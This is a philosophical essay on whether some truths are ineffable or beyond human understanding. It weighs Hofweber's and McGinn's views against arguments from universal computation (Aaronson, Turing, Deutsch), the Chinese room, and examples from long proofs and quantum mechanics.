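Pruss (2025), in *The unthinkable and the ineffable*, gives an even easier way to name a fact. If Alice is thinking about exactly one fact, we can stipulate that the sentence "Xyzzies" expresses it. We can then use the sentence without knowing what Alice has in mind. Pruss notes that this might not work for a fact that nobody could think about without also thinking about two others, because we might have no way to specify which of the three the sentence expressed.

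Hofweber considers aliens who give us a name for one of their truths. We could then use the name to say that this truth is true. If that counted as stating it, no truth would be ineffable, but he thinks this would be too shallow a reason to reject ineffable truths. He therefore excludes names for facts from the means we can use to state a truth. He does allow names for ordinary objects, since people routinely pick these up from others, as everyone alive today did with "Socrates".

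A fact isn't ineffable either if people could state it by extending their present-day language. In 1800 no English speaker could have stated that electrons have spin, but a visitor from the future could have taught them how. Under Hofweber's proposed test, a fact is beyond us in principle only if creatures who knew it and had mastered our language could never communicate it to us.

He also excludes facts that are merely too long to state. The earth has about 10²⁴ grains of sand, so there are roughly 5 × 10⁴⁷ distances between pairs of grains, far too many for anybody to list. But a person could state any one of them, and with unlimited time and memory could state them all.

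Another apparent example fails for a different reason. If nobody ever thinks about a certain pebble, that fact seems unthinkable, because anybody who thought it would make it false. But the thought itself would be easy to have.

### Why people never run into the ineffable

Hofweber says the most likely kind of ineffable fact would have a structure that human thought can't represent. A honeybee can represent where the nectar is, but not that Greece has an economic crisis. People can represent both, but they need more than one kind of sentence to do it. "The bolts are rusty" attributes a property to objects. "The bridge fell because the bolts were rusty" joins two complete sentences with "because", and a sentence of the first kind doesn't seem able to express that connection. If people need several structures to describe what they know, there may be others they lack, and aliens couldn't supply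 one by teaching people a new name.

Hofweber thinks that, on the usual assumptions about facts, some are probably ineffable. In a 2017 post on Oxford University Press's blog, he allows that by luck, brains of our size may be just good enough to represent everything, but he doesn't think we should expect this.

If there are many such facts, it is puzzling that nobody seems to run into one. People don't open a door and find something they can see but can't describe even in thought. Hofweber explains this with a comparison from mathematics. Someone who knows only the whole numbers, positive and negative, can add, subtract and multiply forever without reaching a fraction. There are infinitely many fractions between 1 and 2, but reaching them takes division.

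Human thought may be similar. Perhaps whenever people can represent an event or a fact, they can also represent its cause or explanation. Looking for causes and explanations would then never take them outside what they can represent, however much lay beyond it. Hofweber calls this the sub-algebra hypothesis. In *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation* (2018), he argues that it supports humility in metaphysics but not in ordinary inquiry. People asking why the sky is blue needn't worry about ineffable facts, but people asking whether everything is material should, because everything they can represent might be material even if much else is not.

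This hypothesis is awkward for McGinn, although Hofweber doesn't apply it to him. People can represent the fact that brains produce consciousness. If they can represent the explanation of any fact they can represent, they can represent the explanation of consciousness, even if countless other truths are beyond them. McGinn could reply that consciousness is an exception, since Hofweber says only that the pattern holds in general. But McGinn would need a reason to expect an exception there.

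### Hofweber's case that every fact is expressible

Hofweber then questions an assumption behind his own arguments, that facts exist independently of us as a collection and we manage to represent some of them. He thinks this assumption rests on a misunderstanding of how people talk about facts.

His alternative begins with the word "something". If a girl wants a unicorn, it follows that she wants something. Since there are no unicorns, "something" here generalizes from sentences like "She wants a unicorn" rather than referring to a thing in the world. Hofweber treats "Ann said something" the same way, as a generalization from sentences rather than a relation between Ann and an object called a proposition. It amounts to a list joined by "or": Ann said that it was raining, or that snow is white, or that grass is green, and so on through the sentences of our own language.

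On this view, "every fact is expressible" amounts to saying that people can express the fact that snow is white, and the fact that grass is green, and so on. Each claim in this list is true, because it uses a sentence of our language to express the fact. So every fact is expressible, and no aliens, however advanced their technology, could know facts that we could not in principle express.

One objection is that there are more facts than sentences. English has infinitely many sentences, but there are provably more real numbers, and it is a fact about each one that it is a real number. Hofweber answers by letting sentences contain a variable, as in "x is a real number", where x can be any object. He doesn't count missing names for objects as a limit on what people can express, so on his view the extra objects don't produce ineffable facts.

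The argument can look like a trick. Hofweber compares it with the claim of a man who says he owns everything but uses "everything" to cover only his own possessions. He replies that the man's "everything" leaves out things that exist, whereas his own "every fact" leaves out nothing, because there are no separate facts for it to omit. He admits that this depends on a disputed and largely empirical question about how people use language, but he thinks the evidence favours his account and concludes that every fact is expressible.

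We can also test this argument on Nagel's nine-year-olds, who could go through the sentences of their own language and conclude that every fact is expressible. One possibility is that their language can already express the facts that only adults understand, once somebody supplies names for the objects involved. In that case, being able to express a fact falls far short of understanding it. The other is that their "every fact" covers only what they can express, and adults can truly say that the children are missing some. The aliens might then truly say the same about us in their language, even though we could not report it in ours. Hofweber denies that they could, but he doesn't explain why our position should be better than the nine-year-olds'.

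A mysterian might also say that the aliens surpass us by knowing something like truths, rather than truths themselves, for which we have no word. Hofweber replies that, whatever this is, it isn't truth, so we would still not be missing any facts. Filcheva (2017), in *The Ineffable and Its Many Manifestations*, likewise argues that philosophers should not describe the ineffable in terms of facts or truths that people cannot represent.

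### Expressing a truth without understanding it

Edward describes a child who knows the rules of chess and sees a player resign when the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves. Both players try to explain how and demonstrate it on the board, but the child can't follow. They run some tests and find that the child will only ever be able to follow fairly simple cases. The child has every concept in the explanation, such as king and move, and could presumably learn to recite it.

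Edward uses the example to defend Davidson. Superior beings might discover truths that a translator could put into English but no human would ever understand. Davidson can accept this, because he denies only that there are truths we can't translate. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) uses Davidson's own work to construct counterexamples to his claim that, because no languages are untranslatable, there are no alternative conceptual schemes.

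Even if Davidson and Hofweber are right about what people can express, some truths may be beyond human understanding. Hofweber agrees that expressing a truth is different from understanding it. He says that people may be unable to comprehend why anything exists, although anyone can state that something does. These arguments don't refute Updike's remark about the dog if he meant that people could never understand the answer.

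The example of the chess child helps McGinn less, because a better memory might cure the child's difficulty but would not supply a missing concept. Hofweber suggests that we could borrow a word from aliens for a property we had no concept of, which might let us represent the property without understanding it. If we borrowed their word for P, we could truthfully say that P explains consciousness and still be as puzzled as before.

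## The reply that all thinking is symbol manipulation

Some computer scientists deny that any mind could have thoughts that people could never follow. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Scott Aaronson (2008) accepts that superintelligent machines are possible but has "real trouble" with the idea that they would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. He argues from the theory of computation, in which the simplest machines differ in what they can compute, but machines above a certain level differ only in speed and memory. If minds are similar, dogs may be below that level, but people are above it, so no mind could be that far beyond our understanding.

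If this is right, it answers McGinn as well as Updike, because a concept we lack would just be a program nobody has run yet.

### Machines with a fixed number of states

A finite automaton is one of the simplest machines that computer scientists study. It has a fixed number of states and is always in one of them. It reads a string of symbols from left to right, and after each symbol a table determines which state comes next. Some states are marked as accepting. The machine accepts the string if it is in one of these when the string ends, and otherwise rejects it. A turnstile works in much the same way, with one locked state and one unlocked state. A coin unlocks it and a push locks it again.

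A machine with only two states can determine whether a string contains an even number of a's. It changes state at every a and stays in the same state for any other symbol. This works even for a string of a million symbols, because the machine doesn't have to store the number of a's.

A harder job is to accept every string made of some a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab or aaabbb, and to reject all other strings. No finite automaton can do this. Suppose one has three states, and we run it separately on a, aa, aaa and aaaa. There are four strings and only three states, so at least two of the strings must leave the machine in the same state. Suppose those two are a and aaa. If we then add a b to each, the machine again ends in the same state for both, so it either accepts both ab and aaab or rejects both. It should accept ab and reject aaab, so it gets one of them wrong.

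The proof works for any number of states, k. Among the strings of 1 to k + 1 a's, two must leave the machine in the same state. If their lengths are i and j, adding i b's to each produces one string the machine should accept and one it should reject, but the machine gives the same result for both. Extra states let the machine handle longer strings, but it will always get some wrong.

### What a tape adds

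In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that can do this job. A Turing machine also has a fixed number of states, but it works on an endless tape of squares. Copeland lists its six basic operations in *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*. The machine can move the tape one square left or right, read the symbol on a square, write a new symbol there, change state, and halt.

To check a string, the machine crosses out the first a, then the first b, and goes back for the next a. If the a's and b's run out together, and no a comes after a b, it accepts the string. Given aaabb, it crosses out two pairs and finds one a left over. The machine needs only a handful of states, whether the string has three a's or three million, because the marks on the tape record its progress.

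This is a real difference in kind, since no number of extra states would let an automaton do what the Turing machine does.

### The universal machine

Turing machines can compute things that simpler automata can't, but obvious improvements to Turing machines don't let them compute anything new. A second tape, for example, makes some jobs quicker, but a machine with one tape can imitate a machine with two by using its odd-numbered squares for the first tape and its even-numbered squares for the second. The one-tape machine takes much longer because it has to go back and forth, but it gets the same answers.

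Turing showed that a single machine could do the work of all the others. Any Turing machine's table is a finite list, so someone can write it out in symbols on a tape. Turing designed a universal machine, which reads such a list, looks up what the other machine would do at each step, and does it. An ordinary laptop is close to being a universal machine, which is why it can play chess and do accounts without rewiring.

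Above this level, a more powerful computer may have more speed and memory, but it can't compute any new functions. A function here is a rule that gives an output for each input, as addition does. A supercomputer can't compute any function that an old laptop couldn't compute with enough time and memory. Even quantum computers, which should be far faster at some problems, compute the same functions.

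A universal machine can also be very simple. In 1996 Yurii Rogozhin described one with four states and six symbols, so its table has at most 24 entries.

### From machines to minds

Applying this to minds requires a claim about what thinking is. In 1976 the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that a "physical symbol system" has what is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. Such a system combines symbols into expressions and can copy, change and erase them. Computers are systems of this kind, and Newell and Simon thought people were too. If such a system is necessary for general intelligence, then any intelligent being, however superior, works by manipulating symbols. Newell and Simon offered their proposal as a hypothesis that evidence might refute.

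The argument then runs:

1. Intelligence is the manipulation of symbols according to rules.
2. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any such manipulation, one step at a time.
3. So a higher intelligence does nothing that a person could not follow, given enough time.

The second premise is safer. As Copeland explains, Turing modelled his machine on a human clerk calculating by rule, so a clerk can carry out each of its steps. Anyone who can follow the table on the postcard can in principle compute whatever any computer can. A dog presumably can't be trained to do this, so the argument also explains why dogs are more limited than we are.

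The first premise is more doubtful. Newell and Simon's symbols stand for things, as words do, but a single connection between two neurons usually doesn't stand for anything. A defender of the argument can replace the premise with the weaker claim that a computer could in principle calculate whatever a mind does, neuron by neuron if necessary. A person with enough paper could still do the calculation, but the steps would be sums about neurons and might look nothing like the mind's reasons for its conclusions.

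Many writers believe that Turing and the logician Alonzo Church established this weaker premise. Copeland calls this belief the Church–Turing fallacy, and finds it in the work of philosophers such as John Searle and Paul and Patricia Churchland. The actual Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can calculate anything a mathematician can calculate with pencil and paper by following exact instructions. It implies nothing about what a brain does when it isn't following instructions, or about what some other kind of machine could do. Whether higher minds are limited to computation is therefore a question about the physical world, and mathematics can't answer it.

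### Playing a higher mind in slow motion

Aaronson was writing about the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that people would upload their brains to computers by about 2045. Aaronson writes that a human who thought ten thousand times faster than normal would be impressive, but that we could still understand a history made by such people "by playing it in extreme slow motion". One day of such a person's thoughts would take about 27 years to play back at our speed. Nobody could compete with them, but in principle we could understand them, whereas a dog can't understand us.

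The example is convenient for Aaronson because a speeded-up human has human thoughts by definition. For other kinds of minds, he relies on the comparison with computers. He points out that there are no machines as far beyond Turing machines as Turing machines are beyond automata, although people might naturally expect them. This is a good reason to distrust the similar intuition about minds, but it doesn't prove it wrong.

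One of his readers, Michael Vassar, asked who was supposed to be above the threshold. Aaronson had cited the Church–Turing thesis as a reason to put himself in the same class as the superintelligent beings of the future. Vassar objected that this class would include brains the size of Jupiter but leave out many humans. He asked whether Aaronson thought that knowing some mathematics made him like one of the giant brains, while most people were like dogs. Aaronson joked that when he learned the union bound, an elementary rule of probability, he could feel his brain expand to the size of Jupiter. He could have answered that anyone who can learn to follow written rules is above the threshold, which includes nearly every adult, even those who know no computer science.

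In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022), Aaronson describes higher minds differently, by comparison with the mathematician John von Neumann. A superintelligent being would exceed von Neumann "in understanding and insight", not merely in memory or speed of calculation, by as much as he exceeded an average person. Aaronson also argues that human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limit, because the width of the birth canal and the brain's need for energy kept them small, and our ancestors had no use for algebraic number theory.

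This sounds like a retreat from the 2008 view that a superior mind would only be faster, but the two views are compatible if insight mainly means finding ideas. Many mathematicians who could never have discovered von Neumann's theorems have learned them from a textbook, so a mind with much more insight than his might also produce results that people could follow.

Aaronson has changed his mind about a different part of the 2008 post, where he guessed that human-level AI was centuries or millennia away. In *On being wrong about AI* (December 2023), he admits that he should have taken the possibility of much faster progress more seriously. He doesn't discuss the slow-motion argument there, and that argument never depended on when human-level AI would arrive.

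### What no computing mind can do

If every mind computes, the limits of computation apply to every mind. The best-known limit is the halting problem, which comes from Turing's 1936 paper. Some programs eventually stop, while others run forever. The problem is to find one method that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether the program will stop.

Suppose a program, H, does this. We can then write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. If H outputs yes, D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs no, D stops.

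Now suppose D is given its own text. If H's answer is that D will stop, D loops forever. If H's answer is that D will loop forever, D stops. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

The proof doesn't depend on how fast H is or how clever its programmer was, and it applies to a galaxy-sized computer as much as to a laptop. For minds that compute, the halting problem is therefore absolutely closed rather than relatively closed, and a higher mind would have no advantage over us in finding a general method.

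A cleverer mind could still do much better than we can on particular programs. Goldbach's conjecture, proposed in 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It is easy to write a program that checks these even numbers in turn and stops at the first one that breaks the rule, but nobody knows whether it would ever stop. Turing's proof rules out a single method for deciding whether any given program will stop, but a cleverer mind might settle this case by proving the conjecture.

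If a truth had a formal proof, people could check the proof line by line. They could even find it without help, by writing out every possible string of symbols in order of length and checking whether each was a valid proof. But with an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of just 100 symbols, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so the search could take far more time than anyone will ever have.

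### Machines that would break the ceiling

In his 1938 doctoral thesis, Turing described machines that could do what no Turing machine can. Copeland explains that such a machine has an extra part, which Turing called an oracle. The oracle supplies in one step answers that no Turing machine could work out, such as whether any given Turing machine will halt. Turing didn't say how an oracle would work.

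A machine with this oracle would solve the halting problem for ordinary Turing machines. It couldn't solve the halting problem for machines that had the same oracle, because it would fail again on a program like D. That would take a stronger oracle, and so on without end. In mathematics, therefore, the ceiling applies only to machines whose every step a clerk could carry out. A being with an oracle in its head would know things that we could never work out with pencil and paper, and its understanding might well exceed ours as much as ours exceeds a dog's.

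Nobody has found a physical process that could serve as an oracle, although Copeland lists many researchers who have speculated about one. Deutsch holds that a universal computer can simulate any physical process, which would rule oracles out. The physicist Roger Penrose, however, thinks that human mathematicians already do something no Turing machine can. Copeland replies that Penrose's argument, if it worked, would show that mathematicians also surpass every level of oracle machine, a result that makes Penrose uneasy.

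The ceiling probably applies to minds, since scientists have so far found no evidence that brains contain oracles. Later findings could change that conclusion.

### Brains without paper

Strictly speaking, a brain without external memory is a finite automaton, although an enormous one, because it lacks the unlimited tape of a Turing machine. If each of its 86 billion neurons could only be on or off, the number of possible states would have about 26 billion digits.

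The claim that extra power brings no new functions assumes unlimited memory. Laptops, like people, have finite memory, which computer scientists usually ignore because it makes little practical difference, but the limit matters more here. For any finite automaton, a larger one can handle strings that it gets wrong, so there is no level above which all finite machines are equal. Paper helps people a great deal, but the supply is finite and people still have to find the right page.

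Deutsch accepts that these limits are real. In *David Deutsch*, an interview for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked him why machines would be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans. Deutsch answered that all the limits of our hardware come down to speed and memory. Some travelling-salesman problems, for example, which involve finding the shortest route through a set of cities, would take anyone longer than the age of the universe to solve. But he thinks that any other being has the same sort of limits, and that computers can make up for ours, as he argued against Rees.

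### From universal computers to universal explainers

Rees might answer that an alien brain has special equipment for certain concepts, which no amount of speed or memory would give us. Deutsch told Patel that such equipment could only be another computer. He argued that because the parts of a brain affect each other through electrical signals and chemicals, a device that computed the right signals could replace any part. A person born without the part needed for love could therefore have an artificial one fitted.

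This argument differs from the one about pencil and paper. If we needed a new part in our heads to grasp what the aliens grasp, the mysterian would be right that people as they are now couldn't grasp it. Deutsch would still have shown that our descendants could overcome the limitation.

His claim that people are universal explainers goes further. He told Nautilus that "people" includes humans and any beings elsewhere in the universe with the same ability. Barnum (2012) summarizes the reasoning in *The Beginning of Infinity*, a review of Deutsch's book for Physics Today: all regularities in nature have explanations, so problems are solvable, and if we fail to solve one, we haven't acquired the knowledge we need. Barnum finds many of Deutsch's arguments persuasive but calls his conclusions "often sweeping", and thinks Deutsch may give explanation too much weight compared with other uses of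 reason.

A sympathetic blog post, *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, derives the idea of universal explainers from the Church–Turing thesis, but the idea doesn't follow from it. A laptop can run any program that somebody installs, but it can't necessarily write that program. If human brains are universal and some possible mind understands consciousness, then a brain with enough extra memory could run whatever program that mind runs. But being able to run the program doesn't answer McGinn's claim that our ways of forming concepts will never lead us to that program.

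So Deutsch needs another premise, about software, and his argument depends mainly on it. He thinks people can reach any explanation by guessing and then criticizing their guesses. According to *Book review*, an online summary of his case, you either have the ability to create explanations or you don't, and if you have it, it has no limits.

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch supports this with other systems that became universal in a single step. In a script with a picture for each word, people can write only the words that have pictures. With an alphabet, they can write every word in the language, including words nobody has invented yet. The comparison is suggestive, but we can tell that an alphabet covers every word because we know that words are strings of sounds. Nobody knows what all the possible explanations are like, so nobody can check whether human minds cover them.

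Patel doubted that creativity is all or nothing. A cat that wants to get through a closed door may climb onto a counter and jump at the handle, although it has never seen another cat do this. The cat seems to be making a guess and testing it. Patel suggested that if cats have a limited form of creativity, humans might have a limited form too.

Deutsch replied that the cat's genes contain a very sophisticated program for dealing with unfamiliar surroundings, such as undergrowth, and that another cat would do the same in the same situation. He contrasted this with people telling a scary story around a campfire, which he thinks takes much less sophisticated programming but is creative. He may be right about cats, but even if no animal is a limited explainer, one could still exist, and humans could be the first known example.

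Deutsch conceded to Patel that no experiment could refute his theory, but he argued for it on the grounds that each claim that some problem is insoluble turns out to be a bad explanation. He thinks anyone who says something is impossible should explain why, as mathematicians do for undecidable propositions. That demand is fair, and McGinn at least tried to meet it.

Deutsch added that undecidable mathematics wouldn't stop us from understanding physics. If the laws of nature contained a function that nobody could compute, physicists would write it as f(x) and study its properties. They couldn't make some predictions, but that is already true of physics today.

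### Adults who can't read a driving licence

If all people are universal explainers, any of them should be able to understand quantum computing. Patel suggested to Deutsch that this is hard to believe. He cited the National Adult Literacy Survey, in which, by his account, 21 to 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level and couldn't do basic tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence or adding up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether the theory fails if these adults can't explain quantum computing.

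Deutsch answered that some people have brain damage that prevents them from learning such things, but nearly a quarter of the population is far too many for this to be the cause. For most of them, he argued, the obstacle must be software, meaning what they have learned so far and what they want to learn. His example was his friend Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. When Deutsch's relatives were forced to migrate, they had to learn languages they had never wanted to speak, and they learned them quickly. He said that somebody who can't read a licence is in a different culture and would have to learn many new habits of thought as well as facts.

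This is plausible for some of the people Patel had in mind. About a quarter of those at the survey's lowest level were immigrants, who may still have been learning English.

Patel found it mysterious that people would choose to do badly on tests and take lower-paid jobs. He also pointed out that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch replied that the cause might be something nobody has measured, such as how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half. If this treatment depended on some feature of the child's appearance, identical twins would be treated the same way even in different homes.

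That is possible, but Deutsch gave no evidence for it, and he could explain away almost any finding by suggesting an unknown cause of this kind. He didn't need to explain away the twin studies, because genes could greatly affect how quickly people learn without putting any idea permanently out of their reach. Nor do the studies show that there are things a slow learner could never understand. They compare scores on timed tests, while Deutsch's claim is about what people could do with unlimited time and the right help.

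Deutsch made a more damaging concession about apes. He guessed that an ape's brain could run a fully human mind if somebody made intricate changes to its neurons, though he thought it would be highly immoral to put a person into such poor hardware. If so, people understand quantum theory because they have a better program, which no ape could ever write for itself, and not because they have universal brains, since apes have those too. Some other being might likewise have a program that we could never write for ourselves, even if our brains could run it. Deutsch rules this out only by assuming that the ability to explain has no higher level.

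## Whether following the steps amounts to understanding

Aaronson's argument puts people in the same class as any higher mind because a person can carry out, one step at a time, whatever computation that mind carries out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, saw nothing wrong with this at first, although he thought it might take a slowdown by a factor of 10²⁰. But he noticed that the argument might prove too much. A well-trained, very fast, immortal dog could simulate Mathematica, a program that does calculus, and by the same reasoning the dog could understand calculus. (He left open whether Aaronson meant anything that the dog would refute.)

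A dog might be able to learn the rules of a universal machine. Rogozhin's machine needs at most 24, such as "if the card is red and the square shows a circle, draw a triangle, turn the card to blue and move left". Chaser, a border collie, learned the names of more than a thousand toys, so 24 responses to 24 situations may not be too many. Nobody seems to have trained a dog to run such a machine, and a real dog would soon lose interest.

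If a real dog lacks only patience, the ability to follow rules doesn't separate people from dogs. Anyone who argues from universality that people could understand a higher mind therefore has to either say that the trained dog understands calculus, which hardly anybody would, or admit that understanding takes more than carrying out the steps.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) put himself in roughly the dog's position by imagining that he was locked in a room with a rule book in English and a lot of Chinese writing, which he can't read. People outside pass in more Chinese writing, and he follows the rules to choose which shapes to pass back. Unknown to him, the writing contains a story and questions about it. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp and he storms out without paying, and the question is whether he ate it. Searle's answers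 are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't know that they are answers or that the story mentions a hamburger.

Searle attacked the claim that a computer understands a story if it runs the right program. The most common reply is that he is one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and the scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that if he memorized the rules and did all the work in his head, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

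Searle's critics have answered that too, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts. The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block think that a man who memorized the rules would be like someone with two personalities, only one of which knows Chinese. Cole points out that if you asked "How tall are you?" in Chinese, the reply wouldn't give Searle's height. The answers would express the memories and opinions the programmers put in, so anyone who understood the questions would be somebody other than Searle.

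These replies may save the claim that computers can understand, but they don't help Aaronson. Most of Searle's critics, including everyone who makes these replies, agree with him that the man doesn't understand Chinese. Suppose somebody ran a higher mind's program with pencil and paper. If the critics are right, this would create something that understood what the higher mind understands, but the person holding the pencil would be as puzzled as before.

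Bishop (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, defends Searle with the example of a joke. If someone passes a joke in Chinese into the room, the man may send back a suitable response, but he will never get the joke. Bishop thinks the man lacks a conscious feeling that is essential to understanding. Even someone who doubts this can agree that the man is missing something, because he can't retell the joke in English or explain why it is funny.

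### What a person adds

The philosopher Tim Crane, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that if Searle memorized the rules and then went to live among Chinese people, he would soon work out what he was saying. He would notice that people used one of the symbols whenever they ordered a hamburger. A dog could perhaps learn the word for hamburger too, but it wouldn't learn calculus by watching engineers use its results.

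A simple sum shows the difference between following steps and understanding them. Suppose two people add the whole numbers from 1 to 100. One adds them in order, which takes 99 additions. The other notices that 1 and 100 make 101, as do 2 and 99, and so on for 50 pairs, so the total is 50 × 101, or 5,050. Both get the right answer, but the second person can also explain why it is right and can tell almost at once that the numbers up to 1,000 add up to 500,500, while the first would have to start adding again.

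People who understand a computation can often replace many of its steps with a few ideas. The dog can't, and the theory of computation doesn't guarantee that people always can. Turing proved that a universal machine can carry out the steps of any other machine, but not that the person operating it will understand what the steps are for.

Some computations may have no shortcut, as Wolfram holds. A higher mind would have to go through the same steps as everyone else, only faster. The mysterian needs a computation with a shortcut that only the higher mind can use. Deutsch believes no such shortcut exists, but he bases this on his theory of universal explainers, not on the theory of universal machines.

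### The cost of following every step

A person who did one step a second for 80 years, without sleep, would complete about 2.5 billion steps. A computation of 10¹⁵ steps would take about 32 million years, or some 400,000 lifetimes. A single advanced AI chip can do roughly that many simple arithmetic operations in a second. If Yudkowsky's figure of 10²⁰ is right, following one second of a higher mind's thought would take about three trillion years, more than 200 times the age of the universe.

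People could finish faster by sharing the work. If it divided up perfectly, the world's eight billion people could do the 10¹⁵ steps in about 35 hours. In a 1961 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov, summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium for four hours, each doing small calculations and passing on the results. At one step a second each, that comes to about 20 million steps. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian, though the work didn't teach any of them Portuguese.

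Deutsch responds to all such figures by arguing that people lack only speed and memory, which technology can supply. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence*, a critique of his view, objects that radically enhanced people would have a different kind of intelligence, so their success wouldn't show what humans can understand. This is hard to believe of a person with a notebook, but easier to believe of someone with an implant that makes them think 400,000 times as fast.

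Speed may not be the main obstacle, because someone who adds the numbers from 1 to 100 by pairing them off never does the 99 additions. But they still have to keep the pairs, their total and the reason for pairing them in mind at once.

### Fitting more into working memory

The physicist David Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, gives working memory as a striking example of how limited people are. We can't hold more than seven listed objects in mind at once, he writes, evidently because doing so wasn't useful enough for the ability to evolve.

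People get around the limits of short-term memory by grouping things, which psychologists call chunking. Most people who hear the digits 1, 4, 9, 2, 1, 7, 8, 9, 1, 9, 4, 5 will lose some of them, but someone who hears them as the years 1492, 1789 and 1945 has only three things to remember. In 1973 the psychologist William Chase and the computer scientist Herbert Simon reported what chess players remembered after looking at a board for five seconds. If the position came from a real game, a master could put back most of the pieces and a beginner only a few. If the pieces were placed at random, the master did hardly any better than the beginner. The master remembered more of the real positions because he knew which pieces belonged together, not because he had a bigger memory.

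Chunks can contain smaller chunks. If each one summarized seven others, 18 levels would cover 10¹⁵ steps, because 7¹⁸ is about 1.6 × 10¹⁵. A person could then study any part of the computation without holding more than seven things in mind. But this only works if every group of seven has a summary that lets you forget the details. Good computer programs have such summaries, so a programmer can use a sorting routine without remembering how it sorts. A random arrangement of chess pieces has no such summary, and a higher mind's thoughts might not have one that people could use.

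Notation helps in a similar way. Maxwell published his theory of electricity and magnetism in 1865 as twenty equations. In the 1880s Oliver Heaviside used vectors to rewrite the core of it as four, without changing the physics. A vector treats a size and a direction as a single object.

McGinn would say that none of this supplies a missing concept, because his complaint is about the type of problem, not its size. Type and size are harder to separate than he suggests, since people often handle large problems by inventing concepts, such as vectors. But the concept of a vector is built from ideas physicists already had, and McGinn thinks the explanation of consciousness can't be built from ideas we already have.

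### Two proofs that nobody can hold in mind

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled whether one could colour every whole number red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple was all one colour. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which a² + b² = c². Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825. There are more than 10²³⁰⁰ ways to colour that many numbers. The researchers used symmetry and other shortcuts to cut the cases to just under a trillion, and a supercomputer checked them in about two days.

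The proof filled 200 terabytes, which would take a person about 380,000 years to read at a thousand characters a minute. A second program checked it, and mathematicians understand the question, the method and the reason for trusting the check. But they can't learn from the proof why the limit is 7,825. A higher mind might see a reason, or there may be no reason beyond the trillion cases, and so nothing that people have failed to understand.

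A truth can have an enormous proof and still be easy to understand. The logician Kurt Gödel showed how to write sentences of arithmetic that refer to themselves. For a standard set of axioms, one such sentence is "This sentence has no proof from these axioms shorter than 10¹⁵ symbols." If it had a proof that short, the axioms would prove something false. So if the axioms prove only truths, the sentence is true, and its shortest proof has at least 10¹⁵ symbols. It does have a proof, because a finite search through all the shorter strings would show that none of them proves it. Nobody could read that proof in a lifetime, yet anyone who follows this argument knows that the sentence is true. The short argument works because it assumes that the axioms prove only truths, which is not itself one of the axioms.

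The proof of the classification of finite simple groups is long in a different way. About a hundred mathematicians wrote it, in several hundred articles that total more than 10,000 pages. A group is, roughly, a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a square. Simple groups don't break down into smaller groups, much as prime numbers don't break down into smaller factors. According to the theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but one part depended on an unfinished manuscript. In 2004 Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap with about 1,200 more pages.

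Probably no one person has checked every page of the proof. The authors still understood much more than the students in Dneprov's stadium, because they knew what their own parts were for and could explain them to each other. So it makes sense to say that mathematicians understand the proof as a group, just as Searle's critics say the whole room understands Chinese. But then a group can understand something that none of its members does, so a universalist who relies on group understanding has given up the claim that a single person could follow any other thinker.

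### Having a theory without grasping it

The mathematicians who can't say why the limit is 7,825 still know that it is. Vlerick and Boudry think something similar could happen with a scientific theory. Their distinction between having a true theory and grasping it allows four situations:

| Do people have the true theory? | Do they grasp it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Why water is liquid |
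| Yes | No | Quantum mechanics, perhaps |
| No | No, but they grasp a false one | Ptolemy's astronomy |
| No | No, and they couldn't even if somebody gave it to them | Consciousness, according to McGinn |

They think McGinn overlooks the second row, where people have the true theory and are still baffled.

Quantum mechanics shows how this could happen. Suppose a source fires particles one at a time at a wall with two slits, and a detector sits behind the wall. For each slit, physicists calculate a number called an amplitude and square it to get the probability that a particle reaches the detector when only that slit is open. If each amplitude is 0.1, each probability is 0.01. When both slits are open, physicists add the amplitudes before squaring, which gives 0.2² = 0.04, twice the sum of the separate probabilities. At another spot the amplitudes may be 0.1 and −0.1, which add to zero, so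 opening the second slit stops particles from reaching a place they could reach before.

Anybody can do this arithmetic, and experiments confirm the result, but it is much harder to see how the result could be true of a single particle. Vlerick and Boudry use the related example of superposition, in which a particle can be in two places at once. They argue that physicists could still describe the behaviour of particles correctly even if nobody ever grasped this. They compare the physicist to a mathematician who uses infinity in equations but struggles to grasp what infinite space would be like.

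They also quote a remark attributed to Feynman, that if you think you understand quantum mechanics, you don't. They take this to mean that anyone who finds the theory intuitive must have misunderstood it. This is probably too strong, since they also think people may learn to find strange theories less strange.

Unlike the man in Searle's room, the physicist knows that her numbers are about particles and detectors, and she can use the theory to design an experiment that nobody has tried. For Vlerick and Boudry, having a true theory in the full sense requires a connected set of ideas that fits the relevant facts. The man in the room connects no ideas about hamburgers with the symbols. So people who copied out a higher mind's theory would belong in the second row of the table only if they also knew what the theory was about.

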